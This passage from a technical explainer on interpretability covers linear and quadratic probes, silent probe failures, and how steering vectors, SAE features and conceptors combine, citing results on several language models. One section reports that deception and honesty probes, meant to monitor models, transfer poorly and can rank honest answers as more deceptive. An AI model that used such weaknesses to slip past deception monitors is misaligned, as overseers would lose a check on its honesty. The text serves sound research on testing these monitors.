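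Marks's worry was that a probe could latch onto one of these features. If we train a truth probe only on statements beginning with "Bob", then truth and the exclusive-or of truth and "Alice" are the same thing throughout the training data. Suppose the truth signal has a strength of 1 and the exclusive-or a strength of k, in perpendicular directions. The probe learns a mixture of the two, and scores true statements at 1 + k² and false ones at −(1 + k²). On statements beginning with "Alice", the exclusive-or points the other way, so the true statements score only 1 − k². There are three cases:

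- If k is 0.1, the score falls from 1.01 to 0.99 and the probe works as before.
- If k is 1, the score falls to zero and the probe can only guess.
- If k is 3, the score goes from 10 to −8, so the probe is reversed.

The last case is the early layer in the table about Paris, where the match signal (the exclusive-or of truth and negation) was three times as strong as the truth signal.

If every exclusive-or were as strong as the features it combines, a probe would fail whenever anything held constant in training changed, such as the topic, the language or the length of the text. Training data can't vary in every respect, so linear probes would be nearly useless. In practice, they often transfer quite well. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements, and only the switch from affirmative to negated statements reduced its accuracy.

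The likely explanation is that most exclusive-ors are weak. When Marks looked for the directions along which the activations varied most, "not" was the first and "Alice" the third, while their exclusive-or began to appear only at the sixth. *Compressed Computation* gives another reason, based on a small network trained to compute whether both inputs in a pair were on. Linear probes could also read the exclusive-or of two inputs from this network, but going by the published weights, the exclusive-or probe's weight vector was about 2.4 times as long as that of a probe for a single input. Probe training usually penalises large weights, which favours the single input.

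The exclusive-ors most likely to make a probe fail are therefore probably the useful ones, since representing those strongly helps the network. Whether a statement contains "not" is thus a better feature to test than whether Alice said it.

### When a linear probe misses what is there

The reverse error is to conclude from a linear probe's low score that the network lacks the information. DINOv2's summary vector for images of coloured shapes is a clear example, since a linear probe found almost no binding information in it. Besides linear probes, Huang and colleagues trained *quadratic* ones, which multiply the numbers in the activation in pairs, give each product a weight and add up the results. They also trained deep networks. The table shows how much of the information about which objects were present each type of probe could read, and how much of it remained after subtracting what a list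 of the colours and shapes would reveal:

| Probe | All object information | Beyond colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |

Anyone who used only the linear probe would conclude that the summary vector contains almost no information about which colour goes with which shape. The 0.8% figure somewhat understates the linear probe's result, because it subtracts all the colour and shape information that a quadratic probe could read. Subtracting only what a linear probe could read gives about 9%, which is still only a quarter of the quadratic probe's score.

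The deep network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but did only slightly better, so most of the binding information these probes could find is in products of two numbers. A simpler quadratic probe, in which all red objects share one set of weights and all squares share another, still recovered about 39% of the object information. So the vectors follow something like a general rule, and the probe doesn't need to learn each object separately.

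It is less clear whether the network has done the binding itself. The summary vector might record only where there is something red and where there are squares, and a quadratic probe could still find the red squares by multiplying the two at each location. Similarly, if an additive network represented the match and the negation separately, a quadratic probe could multiply them and read the truth of every statement, even though the network had never computed it. A nonlinear probe's success shows that the information is available, but it is weaker evidence than a linear probe's success that the network has computed the result. Neither shows that later layers use the result, as Huang and colleagues also point out.

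The probe therefore shouldn't be too powerful, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives an argument for quadratic probes as the natural next step after linear ones. Lee and Kondor consider two networks that always give the same outputs. Under mild conditions, their final-layer activations can differ only by a reversible linear transformation and a shift. A family of probes should give equivalent results for both networks, since they behave identically. Lee and Kondor prove that if such a family is also a linear space with a limited number of adjustable weights, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes and degree 2 gives quadratic ones.

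A full quadratic probe has a weight for every pair of numbers in the representation, but a smaller version that multiplies two linear scores is enough to compute an exclusive-or. On a task that requires comparing several tokens, Lee and Kondor found that probes of this kind scored 17 to 20 AUROC points higher than linear probes in Pythia models of various sizes.

Extra flexibility can also make a probe worse. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes for social bias in 72 settings with 300 examples each. A small neural network typically scored 0.015 lower in AUROC than the linear probe, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary scored 0.068 lower. The neural network was noticeably better in only four settings. With so few examples, fitting noise hurts nonlinear probes more than fitting additional structure helps them. A low score from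 a nonlinear probe trained on little data is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

### Which tests expose a silent failure?

A probe fails silently when something stays constant in both the training and the test data and then changes in use. A random split into training and test examples can't reveal this, because both halves have the same gap. The remedy is to hold out whole combinations:

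| Probe | Usual test | Combination that exposes the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, trained on affirmative statements | near-perfect | the same facts with "not" |
| Truth, trained on negated statements | perfect | the same facts without "not" |
| Truth of "larger than" statements | high | the same numbers with "smaller than" |
| Honesty, trained on ordinary prompts | near-perfect | prompts that ask the model to lie |
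| Truth of statements about two-item lists | near-perfect | longer lists |
| Colours and shapes, used as evidence of binding | high | the same colours and shapes, paired differently |

A linear probe that misses binding fails without warning only in the situation in the last row. If we test it directly on which colour goes with which shape, we will see its low score, but we may misinterpret it.

Each combination needs a separate score. If 5% of the test statements are negated and the probe gets them all wrong, its overall accuracy can still be 95%.

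Twenty properties that might interact with truth, such as negation, comparison words and instructions to lie, can be combined in about a million ways. Varying one property at a time takes only 80 groups of statements, because each property requires true and false statements with and without it. This would miss failures that occur only when two properties change at once, but it would have caught every reversal described above.

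Negation also allows a check that needs no labels. A truth probe should classify exactly one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. The early probe in the example scored them 10 and 8, so it classified both as true, and we can tell that one is wrong without knowing where Paris is. However, a probe can pass this check without tracking truth, for example by classifying every affirmative statement as true and every negated one as false.

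Comparing the directions of two probes helps predict how well they transfer. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity between probes explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version that accounts for how the test activations vary explained 98%. This version is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Calculating it requires a second probe trained on the new kind of example, and anyone with enough labels to train that probe could use them to test the first one directly.

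Deception probes have the most serious intended use, and they are among the probes that transfer worst. *Cross-dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* trained probes on three datasets to detect deception in five models. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 across datasets. Eleven of the 30 cross-dataset scores were below 0.5, and those eleven must have averaged 0.41 or less for the overall mean to be so low. In those cases, the probe would tend to give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

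Training on more combinations helps, as the joint probe for all kinds of truth showed. But a combination in the training data can no longer test whether the probe generalises, so each new version of a probe has to be tested on a kind of example it wasn't trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann's second experiment is a good example of such a test. Their probes were trained on negated statements and on scientific facts, but never on negated scientific facts, and on those they did little better than guessing.

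## Do steering vectors and feature edits fail without warning?

Unlike a probe, which only reads activations, a steering vector changes them, so its effect depends on everything the later layers do. Some failures are obvious because the text turns to nonsense, but others can look like success if researchers test only the problems where the vector helps. In one small language model, a steering vector raised accuracy on a set of logic problems from 0% to 100%, but on problems the model had already mastered, it lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%.

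### Why exact addition need not have additive effects

If we add two steering vectors u and v to an activation h, the result is exactly h + u + v. Write g for everything the later layers compute, ending in some measure of behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. The effects on behaviour are additive if

g(h + u + v) − g(h) = [g(h + u) − g(h)] + [g(h + v) − g(h)]

This is guaranteed if g is *affine*, meaning a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. The later layers of a language model are not affine, because attention uses exponentials, MLPs use curved functions, and most layers begin by normalising the activation, which rescales it to a standard length.

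Normalisation alone can break additivity, even when the vectors are perpendicular. Suppose h, u and v are perpendicular to each other and each has length 10. Adding u to h gives an activation of length 14.1, so after rescaling to length one, the component along u is 10/14.1, or 0.71. Adding v as well increases the length before rescaling to 17.3, so the component along u falls to 0.58. Steering towards v has therefore weakened the steering towards u by 18%.

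If u and v have length 1 instead of 10, adding v weakens the push towards u by only about 0.5%. Smooth functions are nearly linear over short distances, so the effects of small pushes roughly add up. But small pushes may not change behaviour enough to be useful.

### When a single vector fails

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the training data that a vector would work badly. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun computed the steering vector as the average difference, over 250 questions, between the activation after the answer that shows the behaviour and the activation after the other answer. Braun then tested how far the vector moved the model's preference between the two answers on 500 new questions.

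One useful sign was *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. When agreement was high, steering had a larger effect and pushed fewer questions in the wrong direction. In the six least steerable sets, the individual differences pointed in scattered directions, and some were perpendicular to the vector.

This is close to a test of additivity. The two activations in each pair share a question and differ only in the answer, so if the representation were additive, their difference would be the same for every question and the agreement would be 1. At the opposite extreme, the shifts for the imaginary "not" in the section on negation cancel out, leaving no vector to steer with.

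Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. However, random variation between questions could also cause low agreement. High agreement doesn't rule out an interaction either. For example, in the non-additive network from the first section, the two possible shifts for "square", (1, 2) and (1, 5), both have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with their average, although one is more than twice as long as the other.

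Another useful sign was the gap between the two groups of activations along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. The gap alone may be less informative. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the size of the gap and the strength of the behaviour in the model's text.

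As the steering strength increased, the target behaviour became stronger, peaked and then weakened, while the text became steadily less coherent and less relevant. On a scale from 0 to 100, relevance averaged 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting. Steering slightly outperformed prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for the same model) but did much worse at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1).

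None of these failures is hard to detect. Anyone who reads the steered text will notice that it is incoherent, and the reversed questions are visible if the test scores each question separately, though an average can hide them.

### A vector that only changed the label

The logic problems come from *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026). They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it correctly said that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but also incorrectly said that "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Alice is married to Alice".

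Yuan and Vlachos computed a steering vector from the difference between activations on problems the model got right and problems it got wrong, and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they applied it only to the rules the model failed on, accuracy rose to 100%. They didn't apply it to the other rules, so performance on those didn't change.

With the vector applied, the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of 500 problems from rules it had already mastered. Steering had made that label more likely regardless of the problem. Adding a constant to the label's score had the same effect on accuracy. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Adding the vector only at the final label corrected all the original errors, while adding it only during the reasoning corrected none.

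A fixed vector was unlikely to do better, because repairing the reasoning would require steering towards "contradiction" for a person married to herself but not for a mutual friendship.

Yuan and Vlachos's table of steering strengths conflicts with their claim that no strength corrects the errors without damaging the other rules. The table shows 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark, including both kinds of rule, at strengths from 0.25 to 1. Accuracy drops to 68% at 1.5, the strength they used for the main test. If the table is right, weaker steering would have corrected the errors without damaging the other rules. Even then, the vector could be only a label bias, because the model might already have given contradictions a lower entailment score and only needed a different threshold.

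The usual check for side effects would probably miss this failure, because researchers typically test an edited model on unrelated tasks, such as trivia, where "contradiction" is never a possible answer. To detect it, researchers need to test on problems that use the same labels and that the model could solve before the edit.

### Adding several vectors

Some problems with combining vectors are visible in the vectors themselves. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that longer vectors dominate a sum, and that some pairs of vectors oppose or duplicate each other. In its data, the vectors for concise and expert tones had a cosine of −0.45, and those for casual and empathetic tones had a cosine of 0.46. If we rescale each vector to length one and add a pair, the push along each vector is 1 plus the cosine, which is 0.55 for the first pair and 1.46 for the second.

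A common remedy is to make the vectors perpendicular. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes one version, which removes the second vector's component along the first. This can further reduce the push along the second vector. For "concise" and "expert", the push along "concise" rises from 0.55 to 1, but the push along "expert" falls from 0.55 to 0.35, because the method deletes part of the "expert" vector and leaves the opposing "concise" vector intact. Adding the original vectors at a strength of 1.82 each would give a push of 1 along both, but the total push would be 1.9 times as long as either original vector. Averaging the vectors, which the paper also describes, keeps the total push short but halves each vector's contribution.

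Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested far more pairs than earlier studies. They computed vectors for 19 traits, such as sarcasm, optimism and apathy, and added all 171 possible pairs to the activations of Qwen3-8B. A language model scored the text for each trait from 0 to 100:

| Result | Definition | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits appear | both score at least 50, and neither falls more than 20 points below its score when steered alone | 64 |
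| One trait dominates | one scores at least 50, and the other falls more than 20 points | 67 |
| Both collapse | both fall more than 20 points | 40 |

All 40 collapses occurred in pairs of traits that steering could increase individually. The 16 such traits form 120 pairs, so a third of those pairs collapsed. Traits that the model already showed without steering never caused a collapse.

The experiment doesn't show why. Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at the same layer and at the highest strength they had tested. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 41% longer than either, which could push the activation past the peak that Bas and Novak found. Repeating the test at lower strengths would show whether the traits conflict or the combined vector was too large.

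Other results are mixed. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) found that summing several vectors into one largely failed. Cao and colleagues (2024) had partial success with two behaviours at a single layer. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) successfully combined two instructions by adding each vector at a different layer, but they used one model and a small set of prompts.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) reviewed this history in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* and tested adding vectors at separate layers more thoroughly, using two Llama models and two Qwen models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. One vector changed the language of the answer, and another made it shorter. Each worked best at a different depth, so in the smallest model they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14.

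The score for the combination was the harmonic mean of three measures, which is low if any one of them is low: how often the answer was in the right language, how much shorter it became, and how relevant it was. In general, all four models scored lower with the two vectors than with a prompt asking for a brief answer in the language, and the results varied a lot between languages. Even successful answers could be poor. In one case, the steered model was asked how vaccines protect people and what herd immunity is. It replied in ungrammatical German that vaccines protect against infections and that no infection means no illness and no pain, but didn't mention herd immunity.

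The vectors for language and conciseness were nearly perpendicular in most layers but overlapped slightly in later ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that perpendicular vectors combine more reliably and that this overlap could explain the weak results. The overlap was larger for languages that need more tokens for the same text, so it may partly reflect length in tokens.

But the cosines compare the two vectors at the same layer, whereas the experiment added them at different layers. Eight layers have transformed the language vector's effect by the time it reaches layer 14, so the relevant angle is the one between that transformed effect and the conciseness vector. The late-layer overlap also appears after both vectors have been added. And even perpendicular vectors can weaken each other, as the normalisation example showed. The main experiments don't include a version with both vectors added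 at one layer, so they can't show how much using separate layers helped.

### How additive are the effects of SAE features?

An SAE rebuilds an activation as a sum of features, so one might predict the effect of several features by adding up their individual effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures how well this works.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features in one of the model's activations. They removed the contributions of a subset of these features and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE couldn't reconstruct. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded one number, such as how much the model preferred the correct form of a verb. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so they sampled 384. They used 256 of these to fit a prediction formula and the other 128 to test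 it.

The *first-order* formula has a constant and one number for each feature. The *additivity residual* is the share of variance in the model's responses that the best first-order formula leaves unexplained. It is one minus R², as in the first section, but calculated from behaviour instead of activations. A *pairwise* formula also has a number for each of the 120 pairs, which it adds when both features are present.

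Here are two imaginary pairs of features:

| | Reinforcing pair | Competing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Response with neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| First feature only | 4 | 4 |
| Second feature only | 2 | 3 |
| Both features | 9 | 3.5 |
| Prediction for both from the separate effects | 6 | 7 |
| Interaction | 3 | −3.5 |
| Additivity residual | 0.05 | 0.32 |

For the reinforcing pair, the interaction is 9 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 3. The best first-order formula misses each of the four responses by 0.75, so its mean squared error is 0.56, about 0.05 times the variance of the responses (11.19). With only two features, the pairwise formula fits perfectly.

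An interaction can be large even when the residual is small, just as it can be when R² is high. Here the real response to both features is 50% larger than predicted from their separate effects, though the first-order formula still puts the four responses in the right order. It gets the order wrong for the competing pair, predicting 4.4 for both features and 3.1 for the first alone. Anyone relying on it would use both features, although the first alone works better.

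Ma and colleagues tested three models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, on six behaviours, including copying names, recalling facts and comparing numbers. At the main layer they studied in each model, the typical residual was between 0.015 and 0.082, so first-order formulas explained more than 90% of the variation. At the earliest layers they tested, residuals ranged from 0.11 to 0.32.

Two other results fit the explanation that later layers cause the interactions. The residual was usually smaller when fewer layers remained, though not for name copying in Llama. When the researchers removed only half of each feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings, as we would expect if the effects of smaller changes are closer to additive.

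The choice of features also matters, because the SAE's own features have more nearly additive effects than arbitrary directions do. Ma and colleagues divided the same total contribution among 16 random mixtures of the original features, spanning the same part of the activation space. The residual was higher for the mixtures than for the original features in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral, it rose from 0.022 to 0.120.

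The first-order formula already ordered the subsets well, but adding pairwise terms improved the predictions in every setting. Average *rank fidelity*, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses on the test subsets, rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The improvement is larger for choosing the subset with the strongest response, where the shortfall from the best available choice fell from 2.7% of the range of responses to 0.5%.

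The results were much worse for steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 published SAE steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B and added different combinations of them, each at its own layer. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. This time they sampled 1,024 combinations and used half to fit the formulas:

| Formula | Unexplained variance | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
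| First-order | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise | 0.389 | 0.779 |

The separate contributions explained only about a third of the variation. Pairwise terms helped a lot overall, but in four of the 14 subjects they made the ranking worse. In law, rank fidelity fell from 0.51 to 0.42. The pairwise formula had 137 parameters estimated from 512 combinations, so it may have fitted patterns that didn't generalize.

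The steering result is consistent with the small residuals above because the experiments differ. Removing features that are already active keeps the activation closer to normal than adding new ones at 16 layers. Measuring accuracy also creates interactions, even when the directions' effects add up exactly. If the model needs a push of 1.5 to correct an answer and two directions each provide 1, neither changes the accuracy alone, but together they do. The number of directions matters too. In a smaller version of the experiment, the unexplained variance was 0.26 with six directions and 0.79 with 20.

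Reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, doesn't predict these errors. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, its correlation with how often the first-order formula got the direction of a change wrong was between −0.11 and −0.01. The additivity residual did better, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43, partly because it uses the same test subsets as the error rate.

### Filters, gates and pair terms

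A *conceptor* is a matrix that multiplies the activation, whereas a steering vector is added to it. To build one, we collect activations from examples of a concept and find the perpendicular directions along which they are strongest. If the average squared size of the activations along a direction is σ, the conceptor multiplies that component by

σ / (σ + 1/α²)

where α, the *aperture*, is a setting chosen by the user. With α = 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 90% of its size, and one with σ = 1/9 keeps 10%. This makes the conceptor a soft projection, which shrinks each direction by a different amount instead of keeping or deleting it completely.

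Conceptors can be combined with formulas for logical operations. If C is the conceptor for a concept, NOT is I − C, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. A direction that C keeps at 90% is therefore kept at 10% by NOT. For two concepts A and B, the formula for AND is

(C_A⁻¹ + C_B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

and OR is the NOT of "NOT A AND NOT B". If both conceptors keep a direction at 90%, AND keeps it at 82%. If one keeps it at 90% and the other at 10%, AND keeps about 10% and OR about 90%.

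Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, compared conceptors, which filter activations, with two kinds of vector addition in Gemma-2 models. They counted a setting as degenerate if it made the text more than twice as long as normal, which usually meant repetitive nonsense. This happened in 13% of settings when they blended the filtered activation with the original, compared with 30% and 58% for the two kinds of addition. Replacing the original entirely made steering stronger but raised the rate to 38%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to addition, because neither baseline used the usual difference between positive and negative examples.

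The evidence for the logical operations is thinner. The researchers tested two pairs of concepts in one model, using multiple-choice questions. For attitudes to abortion and LGBTQ rights, AND raised the average probability of the option that matched both concepts from 0.29 to 0.34. "Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22. These changes are in the right direction but small, and the researchers reported the best setting for each method. The formulas apply only to the layer where the conceptor acts, so later layers can still cause interactions.

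A follow-up by much the same team, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, compared the steered text of five models with their normal text. A language model judged which text expressed the target more strongly, and ties counted against steering:

| Method | Wins against normal text |
|---|---|
| Conceptor | 47.1% |
| Conceptor reduced to one direction | 50.1% |
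| Adding a mean-difference vector | 13.4% |
| Prompting | 74.4% |

Conceptors clearly beat addition, but the version with one direction did as well as the full one. So the advantage doesn't seem to come from representing a concept with several directions, which was the original reason for using conceptors. Prompting did better than both conceptors and addition. This study didn't test how AND, OR and NOT affect behaviour.

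Building a conceptor takes about 100 sentence pairs and 30 seconds per concept on a 9-billion-parameter model. A conceptor is a full matrix, so for activations with 4,000 numbers it has 16 million entries, while a steering vector has 4,000.

*Learned gates* vary the strength of steering vectors. Kang and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues that trains a gate to set the strength for each token and trains the vectors to be more nearly perpendicular. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) replaces the vectors with learned input tokens. Both approaches need extra training that ordinary steering vectors don't need.

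A gate could prevent a vector from acting where it does harm, but it could also hide what the vector does. Yuan and Vlachos applied their vector only to the rules that the model failed on, as a perfect gate would, and the label bias looked like a complete repair. Any test of a gated vector should therefore also run it with the gate always open.

Polynomial SAEs, such as PolySAE from the section on crowded directions, add terms for combinations of features with little overhead. These terms describe interactions already in the activation, but they can't capture the kind Ma and colleagues measured, which arise in later layers.

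Fitting pairwise terms to behaviour addresses that problem directly, but it requires many runs of the model. The pairwise formula ranked subsets better than the first-order one in only nine of 18 settings with 160 subsets per prompt, and in all 18 with 224. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 120 for 16 features to 4,950 for 100.

### Which failures does ordinary testing catch?

People usually evaluate a steering vector by trying several strengths on new prompts and scoring both the target behaviour and the quality of the text. This catches vectors that are too weak or too strong. Low directional agreement among the training differences can also identify some bad vectors before use, but only if the training examples vary in the relevant way. If every example is affirmative, the differences may agree perfectly and still point in the wrong direction for negated sentences.

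Testing vectors one at a time can't reveal conflicts between them. In all 40 pairs of traits that collapsed, both vectors had passed their separate tests. But the failure is easy to notice once someone runs the pair, because the traits disappear from the text. Testing every pair is feasible for a small collection of vectors, and it may catch most of the problem. In the experiments that removed SAE features, pairs typically accounted for about three-quarters of the additivity residual.

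A proper test of a pair of steering vectors needs four conditions: no steering, each vector alone, and both together. It also needs more than one steering strength, to distinguish a conflict between the vectors from steering that is too strong. The choice of pairs also matters, because object edits in CLIP worked almost perfectly except when the two objects shared a colour or a shape.

Interactions between SAE features are harder to notice. If the first-order formula leads to the wrong combination, the model still produces normal text, and only a direct comparison with other combinations shows that another works better. The label bias Yuan and Vlachos found is the clearest silent failure, because the steered model gives fluent, well-formed answers and scores perfectly on the problems the vector was meant to fix.
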